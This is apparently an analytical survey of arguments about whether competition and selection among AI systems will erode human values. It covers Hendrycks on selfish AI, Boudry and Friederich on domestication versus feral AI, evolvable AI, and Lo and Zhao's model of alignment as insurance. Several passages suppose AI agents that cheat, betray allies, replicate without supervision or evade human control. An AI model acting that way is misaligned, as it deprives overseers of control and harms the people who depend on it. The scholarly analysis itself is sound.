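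Carlsmith's interviewer pointed out that competition has produced many of the things people value. Carlsmith answered with a story in which a small fish creates a middle-sized fish, which can then create a big fish that will eat the middle-sized one. The middle-sized fish has reason to be glad that the process went this far and also to stop it now. He added that market competition has worked well under laws that restrain violence, and that markets serve people in proportion to their wealth. If humans come to own little of the economy, markets may do little to meet their needs.

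He also did not think that intelligent winners would necessarily discover what is good and do it. If believing false things about one branch of mathematics made people more powerful, selection would still favour minds that were good at mathematics in general, but it might also favour minds with a blind spot for that branch. If morality were like this, competitors could know the truth about it and still lose the motivation to act on it.

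Carlsmith did not expect the winners to be mindless. Real locusts destroy their own food and cancers kill their hosts, so neither would do well in a long interstellar competition. A successful competitor would need science, planning and very good spaceships. Before judging such a future, Carlsmith said, he would want to know the moral status of the minds running it, which might or might not be conscious. He was also uneasy about stopping competition, because that could freeze today's flawed moral views in place.

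### Rest, comfort and play

Selection would affect leisure in the same way, and some kinds would probably survive better than others. Rest would survive only where it raised productivity enough to make up for the lost working time, as Hanson had argued, and copies that last a single working day would need little of it.

Comfort may last longer because virtual comfort takes so few resources to provide. In the online reading-group discussion *Superintelligence 18*, a participant challenged Hanson's view that even poor uploads could enjoy luxurious surroundings, arguing that uploads who cared about luxury would lose to those who were indifferent to it and gave their whole minds to the job. Hanson agreed that the surroundings must not be too distracting, but thought they could still be luxurious. His answer holds if pleasant surroundings improve work slightly or have no drawbacks at all. If they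 have even a slight drawback and no benefit, uploads who do without them would eventually win.

Bostrom pointed out in 2014 that play occurs mainly among young animals, who learn skills from it, and that an upload copied as a skilled adult has less to learn. Play can also lead to unexpected discoveries, which makes it useful at any age.

Copying could make this kind of exploration extremely valuable while leaving almost no workers doing it, as an example with invented numbers shows. A worker earns $100 a day by a known method. Trying a new idea takes a whole day and has a 1% chance of revealing a method that earns $110. One attempt therefore adds an average of 10 cents to each remaining day's earnings, and is worthwhile only if more than 1,000 days of work remain. A million copies who share their discoveries would recover the cost of an attempt in less than a day. But they would need only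 about 100 attempts to find the better method, which is a ten-thousandth of one day's labour.

### Millidge on values that competition creates

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave the most developed case for optimism in a keynote at a San Diego workshop in December 2025. Millidge (2025) asked what would happen if trillions of AI systems competed and none took over, a scenario he called "AI polytheism".

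He started with an example from nature. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single best plankton has replaced the others. One reason is that improving one ability usually takes energy from another. Another is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common. When one species is very successful, selection favors specializing against it in every other species, which reduces its advantage and leaves room for types with different strengths.

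This is a good argument against the prediction that competition would leave only one kind of creature. It doesn't show that any of the surviving creatures would be worth caring about, and Millidge admitted that plankton presumably have no values.

He argued mainly that human values also came out of harsh competition. Affection and friendship help animals that need allies, and curiosity and play help them learn. Anger and envy lead them to punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Societies then turned these drives into ideas such as justice, duty and liberalism, which allow large groups to cooperate. He thought slack, meaning freedom from competitive pressure, mostly lets creatures drift at random, often toward things they would not value.

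The game theory behind this is simple. Suppose two traders who deal honestly each gain 3 per round. A trader who cheats an honest partner gains 5 once, after which neither trusts the other and each gains 1 per round. If the chance of another round is always w, honesty is at least as good as cheating when

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w),

which means w must be at least 0.5. If the chance of meeting again is 90%, an honest trader can expect 30 in total and a cheat only 14.

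Millidge listed the conditions under which such cooperation produces values:

- Agents have roughly equal power and can gain from trade.
- They remember one another's behaviour and can communicate.
- Cheating is possible, so that they need ways to prevent it.
- They can't calculate the best move in every situation, so they rely on general rules such as "do not steal".

AI systems might not meet these conditions. One could become stronger than all the others combined. If they could read one another's minds, cheating might disappear, along with the values that exist to prevent it. They might merge instead of trading. Or they might be clever enough to work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them, and so not need general rules.

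### Trust without anyone who feels it

Commenters on the published talk thought it proved less than it seemed to. One agreed that machines might develop trust, reputation, affection and play, but called it a "sleight of hand" to equate these with the human values people fear losing. The commenter argued that the machines' coalitions need not include humans, or any machine able to appreciate them, and that corporations also have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only corporations would be dead.

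Another commenter distinguished caring about a friend for their own sake from being friendly because it is useful. People quickly drop habits they adopted for their usefulness when circumstances change, as when someone switches to a better appointment calendar. An AI system that cooperated because it was useful would betray its allies as soon as it noticed that betrayal would benefit it more. A sufficiently strategic system wouldn't need curiosity or play either, because it could decide to explore whenever exploring was worthwhile. This fits Robson and Robalino's finding that inherited tastes are most useful to creatures that can't foresee the consequences of their choices.

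In reply, Millidge conceded that competition doesn't reliably produce goodness, though it can and did in human evolution. He still thought cooperation might be a common outcome, but accepted that it might exclude humans and might not resemble the values people think of as good.

The trading example supports the commenters, because its formula includes gains and the chance of meeting again but not affection. However, sincere loyalty could beat calculation in one case, when partners can inspect each other's motives. They will then prefer an ally who would never betray them to one who is always checking whether to. The mind-reading that Millidge expected to make some values unnecessary could therefore make real commitment an advantage. But inspectors could confirm that a machine was committed without learning whether it felt anything.

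### Whether values and competition will come apart

All these arguments depend on agents' values affecting how well they compete. Shulman and Christiano had argued that they might not, since a patient agent can copy its rivals' methods and pursue its own values later. According to a reply posted online in 2022, patience is not enough, because an agent must also make sure that its successors still share its values. This is harder for an agent with particular requirements, because it has to check its successors, while an agent that is happy for any successor to hold power can spread and experiment freely.

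Suppose careful agents double only nine times in the time reckless ones double ten times, because they stop to check their successors' values, and that this checking works perfectly. Each careful agent ends up with 512 successors who share its values, while each reckless agent ends up with 1,024 successors, not all of whom do. If 5% of the reckless agent's line loses the original values at each doubling, 613 successors still hold them, so recklessness is the better policy even for an agent who cares about those values. If 10% loses them each time, only 357 still hold them, and checking is better. At a loss of about 6.7% per doubling, both policies produce the same number of successors with the original values.

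The 2022 post concluded that competition may favour an intermediate amount of stability, in which values persist for a while but keep changing. Its author conjectured that the best amount is lowest near new territory or new kinds of technology, where fast growth helps most and successors are hardest to predict. The author gave this kind of continuing competition a probability of more than 30%.

If that is right, no group can count on postponing its pleasures until the competition ends, because its descendants may no longer want them. Agents who insist on conscious successors would have an especially hard time, since nobody knows how to check for consciousness. But the author also saw some comfort in continuing competition, which would work against machines that pursue one arbitrary goal forever and might produce something more like an alien species. The author guessed that a future run by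 such a species would be about 10% as good as one that humans controlled, and suggested trying to build successors whose own flourishing would be valuable.

### Evidence that could bear on the premise

Researchers can test part of the premise by removing a candidate mechanism from a working system and seeing what the system can no longer do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Gurnee and colleagues, who found a structure in advanced language models that resembles a global workspace. This "J-space" holds only a few dozen active concepts at a time, and the models can still do routine processing such as parsing and classification without it. If they did worse at harder tasks without it, that would be evidence that a workspace is useful enough to keep. The resemblance is functional, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models experience anything.

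*Agentic Large Language Models* also compares plain language models with agents built around them. Whether a plain model has a workspace is debated. Agents come closer to having one, because their perception, planning and action modules draw on a shared memory. Developers build agents this way to make them more useful, and in doing so they currently seem to be adding a feature that one leading theory associates with consciousness. This is modest evidence against the view that competition will remove consciousness, though that could change if someone finds a more efficient design.

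Such tests have limits. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) points out that removing a shared channel can show that a system depends on it without showing what information it carries. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) uses separate measures for three families of theories, such as how well an agent can tell when it is right and how widely information spreads through the agent, but it doesn't directly calculate the quantity that integrated information theory equates with consciousness. People who think only living things can be conscious could accept every measurement and still deny that the machine feels anything.

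Experiments on leisure and trust would be easier to interpret. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) replaces bankrupt AI agents with new ones, and includes a comparison in which traits vary and pass to successors but an agent's success doesn't affect whether it is copied. This separates the effects of selection from changes that would have happened anyway. Researchers could use the same design to test whether a preference for exploring or for keeping promises spreads when agents compete, and how the result changes when the agents can read one another's code.

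The most direct test of whether consciousness would survive competition might come from attempts to build AI without it. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) proposes AI systems designed so that no theory of consciousness could apply to them, in the hope that machines would then keep helping humanity instead of replacing it. If such systems matched ordinary ones at the same cost, useful work would not require any of the features those theories describe. If they always performed worse, at least one of those features would contribute to useful work, though it might not be the one that makes a mind conscious.

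## Competing AI systems as the population under selection, 2023 to 2026

In the 2020s several writers began to treat AI systems, and the organizations that build and use them, as the population under selection. They did so because AI models, unlike Hanson's seeds and Bostrom's uploads, already exist in many copies, and their makers alter them, keep the versions that do well and retire the rest.

In 2020, Allan Dafoe, who then led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, described developers who cut corners on safety because they are afraid of falling behind. He argued that people can sacrifice anything else they value in the same way if giving it up helps them compete. He called this "value erosion" and cited Bostrom's 2004 paper and Hanson's work on uploads as earlier accounts of it. He suggested that global competition may already be eroding some values, including privacy and economic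 equality.

### Hendrycks on why selection would favour selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the full argument in 2023, concluding that natural selection favours AIs over humans. This contradicted a common reassurance that machines won't want power because, unlike humans, they have no ancestors who had to compete for survival. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, traces that reassurance to a 2019 article by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun.

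Hendrycks replied that AI systems will soon have such ancestors, because AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. Systems vary, since companies give their agents different jobs, goals and limits. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less careful company might tell its agent not to get caught. Traits are inherited, because developers build new models from old ones and firms with weak designs copy better ones. Designs also differ in how far they spread, because companies and governments adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals.

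Hendrycks expected the winners to be selfish, meaning that they would spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intended to. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, and so is an AI system that takes over somebody's job. Agents with weak limits have more options than agents with strict ones, so they should do at least as well at any task. Companies would also stop checking an agent's work after a year or so without mistakes, because checking costs money. Among animals, altruism usually depends on kinship or on favours that others can return, and he doubted that either would hold between humans and machines that surpassed them at everything.

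He thought this could happen fast, because several generations of AI might fit into a few minutes and millions into one human lifetime. Even if some developers built altruistic systems, others would build less altruistic ones that outcompeted them. His remedies included better motives for AI agents, limits on what they can do, and institutions that reward cooperation, which is a version of Bostrom's proposal to change which traits are fit.

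The argument about options assumes that buyers care only about results and can't tell a scrupulous agent from an unscrupulous one. But a company liable for what its agent does, or afraid the agent will cheat it too, might pay extra for one that never breaks the rules. So which kind of agent spreads depends heavily on who is choosing.

### Boudry and Friederich on breeding

In their reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think the conditions are too weak to support his forecast.

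They use Godfrey-Smith's 2009 "Darwinian spaces" framework, which treats natural selection as a matter of degree. It places each population along several dimensions, such as how accurately its members copy themselves and how much their success depends on their own features rather than luck. In typical cases, offspring differ from their parents in many small ways, and copying is accurate but not perfect. Marginal cases include most computer viruses, which copy themselves but never mutate, and empires, which grow and shrink without clearly having offspring.

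Boudry and Friederich list several ways in which AI is a marginal case of natural selection. Developers borrow ideas from one another, so the lines of descent are tangled. Engineers sometimes redesign a system from scratch, whereas evolution mostly takes small steps. The most important difference is that engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and people decide which systems to release.

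The first two differences do little to answer Hendrycks. Borrowing spreads a ruthless but profitable design faster than inheritance would, and a large redesign can remove a safeguard as easily as add one. Foresight is the strong objection, and Boudry and Friederich explain it by comparing AI with domestic animals.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, often by killing the ones that bit people. Dogs vary, inherit their temperament and differ in how many offspring they leave, so they meet Lewontin's conditions just as lions do, but with the opposite result. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions, because he uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that AI systems will undergo selection and then predicts the outcome as if nobody were guiding that selection.

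They make a similar point about the gene's-eye view. It is technically correct to say that a cocker spaniel's genes trick breeders into copying them by giving the dog floppy ears, but this explains no more than saying that people like floppy ears.

A domesticated animal or AI system can still be dangerous, because the people who select its traits may want it to be. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

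Hendrycks expected competition between companies to override what any one developer wants. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power as counterexamples. Flying has become much safer over decades of competition between airlines. Passengers avoid airlines with bad records, regulators set standards, and courts award damages. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed Pan Am's poor security, legal settlements helped bankrupt the company. Critics of nuclear power once predicted that competition would erode its safety standards, but nuclear power is now among the safest sources of energy per unit produced.

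Boudry and Friederich admit that AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors or aircraft. A general-purpose AI system could cause harm in far more ways than the few, well-understood ones in which a reactor can fail, and engineers understand aircraft far better than large neural networks. But Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked for centuries without knowing what a gene was. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when a new potato variety turned out to be poisonous, but it didn't make crops selfish.

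Aviation is the weaker of the two examples, because a plane crash harms the airline's own customers. An AI agent that cheats on its owner's behalf harms somebody else, and the owner may well buy another. Nuclear power is a better comparison, since an accident also hurts people who never bought the electricity, and regulators applied much of the pressure for safety that customers could not.

Boudry and Friederich's reply is also stronger against Hendrycks than against Bostrom. In Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, each upload decides for itself which modules to hire. Foresighted buyers control which modules get copied, so the modules count as domesticated under Boudry and Friederich's definition, but human-type minds still disappear, even if nobody breeds for selfishness. Boudry and Friederich recognize that markets can produce outcomes that no participant intended, but the outcome they argue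 against is the emergence of AI systems that want to survive and dominate.

### When Boudry and Friederich would worry

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that truly Darwinian competition among superintelligent machines would be very dangerous. They argue that it would require AI systems to "go feral", like farm animals that escape and choose their own mates. The systems would have to copy themselves without human supervision, vary from copy to copy, and compete for computing power and money. After many generations, they might fight for their own survival much as animals do.

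This could happen by accident or by design. Boudry and Friederich quote a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army walls off ten thousand square miles of jungle and puts a robot factory in the middle. Millions of robots fight for control of the factory, and the winners use it to make more of their own kind.

Boudry and Friederich think that even feral systems might not evolve blindly, because intelligent machines could plan their own development. In 2003, Bradbury said the same about alien civilizations. Hanson's answer, that selection would then act on the plans, also applies here.

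Boudry and Friederich also suggest that blind selection is losing its influence on Earth as a whole. People have escaped the cycle of high birth rates and mass starvation, they control the breeding of most large animals, and they increasingly design their languages and laws on purpose. Boudry and Friederich expect more intelligence to continue the trend. Bostrom called the same fall in birth rates a temporary disequilibrium. Who is right depends on whether anyone can stop the fastest reproducers from taking over again. Foresight alone doesn't ensure that, since each of Hanson's upload lawyers could foresee that her copies would push wages down and still make them.

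### The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made the argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Eörs Szathmáry co-wrote a standard book on the major transitions in evolution. They use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They think the point at which AI can evolve towards ever greater complexity may matter more than the point at which it matches human intelligence.

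They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises by itself in an open environment. This distinction resembles Boudry and Friederich's between domestic and feral. An early example of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a program safely confined to its own computer, in which small pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites appeared in it, followed by parasites of the parasites.

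Müller and colleagues argue that some current methods are moving towards the ecosystem scenario. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a changed version, and tests whether the new version does anything useful. Over time the system also gets better at changing itself.

In the essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, also published by Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry replied that people still choose the tests. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine reproduces only if it does well at programming tasks that humans selected, so Boudry calls this process breeding.

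The two sides disagree on several further points:

- Farmers select cattle for milk and maize for large cobs, which does not make either harder to control. Müller and colleagues note that developers select AI for intelligence, the very advantage that lets humans control other species. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. But a chess program knows nothing about the people running it, and a general-purpose agent may know a lot.
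- Anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose weights are public. To Müller and colleagues this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry points out that thousands of independent breeders produced the medieval varieties of crops and dogs, and that breeders with different tastes pull in different directions. This is a good argument about traits on which they disagree. A trait that nearly all of them reward, such as holding a user's attention, would still spread.
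- Developers may select for obedience, but social media platforms may then select for whatever attracts an audience. Boudry accepts this and compares it with tobacco companies that design cigarettes to be addictive, where the harm comes from human greed and not from blind evolution.

The last answer establishes who is to blame but leaves much of the forecast unchallenged, because people can lose things they value to a profitable product as well as to one that nobody controls.

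The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, stresses in a press release that evolvable AI could inherit improvements its predecessors acquired and could improve by design rather than through random mutation. Steels calls the potential speed of this evolution "deeply alarming". Boudry and Friederich had argued that these same features make AI evolution less Darwinian and therefore less worrying. Design makes the process less blind, but it also makes it faster, so people have less time to notice if it is going in a bad direction.

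Boudry supports a ban on AI systems that replicate in the wild but expects some to escape eventually. He doubts this would be the end of the world. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In a footnote he mentions an exception, the large mammals that prehistoric humans hunted to extinction, but adds that feral AI would face competition from well-behaved AI. A reader commented that feral dogs still wag their tails and would rather lick people than bite them, because humans shaped their ancestors. Escaped AI systems might similarly keep some of their original training, at least for the first generations.

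Boudry also sent a short letter to the journal. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) replied in July, in *Reply to Boudry*, that regulators should not wait for certainty when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. They reported that AI systems had already copied themselves in experiments. They also argued that breeders judge a complex system by its behaviour, and that tests of behaviour easily miss rare disasters. Arithmetic supports the point about tests. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 100,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing the problem, but a billion uses would cause about a thousand failures.

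Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, thought the distinction between breeder and ecosystem was useful but too vague for regulators. They proposed adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks, so that regulators could tell when a deployed system can evolve enough to need controls on its copying.

### Language models without evolved drives

Heylighen, who argued in August 2026 that language models cannot feel, supports Boudry's side of this dispute for a related reason. He thinks that because the models don't have to keep themselves alive, they have no drive to survive, dominate or compete for resources, and that because they get their goals from users' prompts, they lack the motives that stories of AI takeover require.

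He adds that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because both are found throughout the text they learn from, and that the remaining task is to make sure they apply those values well. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, likewise sees no "locus of interest" in a language model, meaning no agent whose survival depends on how well it replicates.

Human text is full of ambition and rivalry as well as kindness, so a model that learns values from it may pick up some of each. Heylighen's argument also describes how language models came to be, which is little evidence of how they will change if companies start keeping the agents that earn the most. Selection can also act on things without drives, as it did when Spiegelman's RNA molecules evolved resistance to a chemical.

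### Lo and Zhao on helpfulness as insurance

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) asked when helping humans would lead to more copies of an AI system, setting aside the question of what AI systems want. Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, had earlier modelled how selection shapes attitudes to risk. He and Chaoyi Zhao posted their draft on 18 November 2026.

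In Lo and Zhao's model, an "instance" is a fixed amount of computing power running a copy of an AI model. Instances that share the same inherited policy form a "lineage", and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment. In each generation, an instance either uses some of its resources to do something useful for humans or uses all of them to make more copies. Lo and Zhao call the first kind of behaviour aligned and the second self-directed, regardless of the system's goals.

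Helping humans in general gives a lineage no advantage, because a healthier human population benefits its competitors just as much. A lineage gains only if humans favour it in particular. Lo and Zhao found a way for this to happen even if humans don't reward the lineage in ordinary times. Instances of a lineage share weights, data and infrastructure, so one fault can stop them all at once. (They note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at the same time on a single mathematical problem in September 2026.) Somebody then has to restore them, and people may choose the systems that have been useful. Alignment therefore works like insurance, putting a lineage at a disadvantage in normal times but improving its chances of being restored after a disaster.

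Let f be the share of a lineage's instances that behave in an aligned way, and p the chance of a shared failure in any generation. An aligned instance leaves a₁ copies after a failure and a₂ in normal times, and a self-directed one leaves b₁ and b₂. The lineage's long-run growth rate is

p · ln(f·a₁ + (1 − f)·b₁) + (1 − p) · ln(f·a₂ + (1 − f)·b₂).

Selection favours the f that makes this largest. The logarithms are there because growth multiplies from one generation to the next.

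Suppose 90% of generations are normal, and in these an aligned instance leaves 1.5 copies and a self-directed one leaves 2. In the other 10%, the whole lineage fails and humans restore only the aligned instances. An aligned instance then leaves 1 copy and a self-directed one leaves 0.1.

| Share of aligned instances | Copies per instance, normal | Copies per instance, after a failure | Long-run growth per generation |
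|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.10 | 48% |
| 30% | 1.85 | 0.37 | 57% |
| All | 1.50 | 1.00 | 44% |

The best share is 30%, the point at which a little more alignment would slow growth in normal times exactly as much as it would reduce losses after failures. Over 100 generations, a lineage with this share typically grows to about 430 times the size of a purely self-directed one that started out equal. The self-directed lineage averages more copies per generation (1.81 against 1.70), but it falls behind because a failure cuts it to a tenth of its size, which wipes out more than three doublings.

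The insurance works only if instances act independently, so that some are aligned when disaster strikes. If the whole lineage behaved one way in each generation, mixing would bring no benefit, and selection would favour whichever pure policy grew faster, which in the example is the self-directed one. This is a serious limitation, because copies of a model tend to behave alike in similar situations. But they work on different tasks for different people, so some variety is plausible.

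### Accuracy and independence

Humans will make mistakes about which systems helped them, and systems may learn to recover by themselves. Let c be the share of its ordinary output that an instance gives up by being aligned, and s the chance that humans judge an instance correctly. Let H be the copies that human help adds after a failure, and h the copies an instance manages without help. If humans offer nothing except restoration, the favoured share is

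f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h/H)/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and never more than one. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is lost because some self-directed instances get restored by mistake, and the third because the lineage can partly restore itself. In the example p is 0.1, c is 0.25, s is 1, H is 0.9 and h is 0.1, which gives 0.4 − 0 − 0.1, or 30%.

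Alignment survives only if two conditions hold. Human judgement must be accurate enough, with

s > [(1 − p)c(1 + h/H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p],

and the lineage must depend enough on human help, with

h/H < (2s − 1)p/[(1 − p)c] − (1 − s).

In the example, selection favours some alignment only if people judge more than 82% of instances correctly. The favoured share of aligned instances is 30% with perfect judgement and 16% at 90% accuracy. Even with perfect judgement, alignment disappears once an instance leaves 0.4 copies after a failure without human help. If that number rises from 0.1 to 0.6 while human help stays the same, an aligned instance leaves 1.5 copies after a failure and a self-directed one leaves 0.6. A purely self-directed lineage then grows by 77% a generation, compared with 72% for one that is 30% aligned, so selection favours no alignment.

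The limits are tighter when failures are rare. Lo and Zhao find that with a 2% chance of failure and a 10% disadvantage from helping, alignment vanishes once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as humans can.

A lineage might also spend resources on learning to repair itself after a failure. In the example, alignment adds 0.9 copies after a failure in exchange for a quarter of ordinary output, or 3.6 copies per unit of output given up. If self-repair yields more copies per unit than that, selection eliminates alignment all at once.

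Rewarding aligned systems in normal times is much more powerful than rescue. If humans give these systems enough extra resources to make up for what they lose by helping, selection favours full alignment. In the example, with perfect judgement, the reward would have to be worth a quarter of an instance's ordinary output. Companies already pay for useful AI, so the case without rewards may be too pessimistic about the present. But customers pay for what is useful to them, which is not always useful to people in general.

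### Dilution and free riding

Both conditions can fail without anyone intending it. If humans can provide only a fixed amount of help, a growing AI population has to share it. In the example, alignment ends when the number of instances has quadrupled, which would take three or four generations. Failures may shrink the population and restore alignment for a while, but a lineage that can grow without human help eventually exceeds the limit permanently. This depends on the kind of help, because hardware has to be divided among instances, while a software repair can serve every copy at once. Lo and Zhao assume such shared repairs in another part of their paper.

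Human judgement can also decline. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort, and everyone benefits from the alignment it produces, including people who never check. Lo and Zhao model two hereditary types of human, one that checks and one that helps at random. If the benefits are fully shared, the checkers have fewer descendants and die out, and alignment disappears too. If checkers keep some of the benefit, checking can survive, but only if enough people do it. In their example, at least 65% of people would have to be checkers for selection to favour any alignment, even if checkers never made a mistake.

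Hereditary types are an odd way to model this, since one human generation lasts as long as 25 to 120 generations of AI. Companies and governments can change their habits within a year, for better or worse. The free-riding problem is realistic, and Bostrom described the same one in 2004. A tax-funded public inspectorate would avoid it as long as voters kept paying for it.

### How much alignment humans would need

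Selection may preserve some alignment and still leave humans worse off. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity adds to human population growth, that self-directed activity reduces it, and that both effects become stronger as AI systems outnumber people. If each unit of activity can add b or subtract d, and nothing limits the influence of AI, humans keep growing only if the aligned share is more than

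d/(b + d).

If help and harm are equally strong, the share has to exceed 50%, so the 30% in the example is too low. The AI population would still help part of the time, but the human population would fall towards zero. If help is three times as strong as harm, 25% is enough and both populations grow. Nobody has measured b or d, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

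Luck also matters when the help people can give depends on their numbers. Alignment then becomes more rewarding as the human population grows and less rewarding as it shrinks. Humans secured lasting growth within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 simulated histories that began identically and differed only in when failures occurred. Humans survived in one history that had five failures in the first generation and died out in another that had only one. The early failures had slowed the growth of AI while humans were still gaining strength.

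In the model, AI systems that cannot recover from failures without people cannot drive the human population to zero. As the human population shrinks, each failure does more damage to the AI population, so the AI systems' harmful influence weakens. This result partly supports Butler's hope that dependent machines would treat people kindly, though it does not require the machines to be kind.

Humans can also refuse to deploy systems that don't help. With perfect judgement and no failures, this works whenever the penalty exceeds the disadvantage of helping. When judgement is imperfect, harsh penalties can favour systems that evade human control over ones that really help. Müller and colleagues compare this danger with antibiotic resistance. If control ends, its effects fade. Suppose humans no longer favour helpful systems, failures are rare, and helping reduces a system's reproductive success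 by 5% per generation. Over 50 AI generations, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems would fall to about 8% of its starting value.

### What is copied, who selects and how fast

The populations in the three kinds of forecast differ in ways that affect how far Hanson's and Bostrom's conclusions carry over.

| | Hanson's colonists (1998) | Bostrom's uploads (2004) | AI systems (2023 to 2026) |
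|---|---|---|---|
| What is copied | Seeds and the behaviour they carry | Minds, and later parts of minds | Model weights, designs and training methods |
| Who or what selects | Distance and empty oases | Employers and other buyers | Developers, customers, regulators and shared failures |
| Length of a generation | 472 years in the worked example | Days or less | Three months to a year in Lo and Zhao's model |

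Nobody does the selecting at the front of Hanson's colonization wave, so nobody can choose to change it. Bostrom's uploads choose their own modules, but those that pay extra for sentimental reasons go broke. Humans today are in a better position to influence selection because AI systems still depend on them for computing power, electricity and repairs. In Lo and Zhao's model, humans can lose that advantage if the AI population can do without their help, even if human judgment is perfect.

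Selection can act more slowly than people expect. Lo and Zhao followed three simulated AI populations after human control ended, with 50 AI generations to each human one. The median time for a population to approach the level of alignment that selection favoured ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human ones, which is at least three centuries. Developers could make the same change in a single cycle by retraining, and Bostrom warned in 2002 that minds able to foresee the winning traits might adopt them at once. Over the next few decades, what developers expect to sell will probably change AI systems more than differences in how often the systems are copied.

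The values at risk have also changed. Bostrom worried about consciousness and leisure, while Lo and Zhao ask whether AI systems serve humans and whether humans survive. By their criteria, a world of thriving people and unconscious machines would be a success. Their model also does not include AI systems that spend resources on enjoying themselves. Such a system would use up resources, as one that helps people does, but humans would not help it in return, so it would lose out to its competitors.

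People could choose to restore such systems anyway. The insurance works for any trait that humans can recognize and want to keep, so it is one way to change which traits selection favors. To protect conscious AI systems, with the other numbers in the example unchanged, people would have to identify those systems correctly more than 82% of the time, and nobody has a test that accurate.
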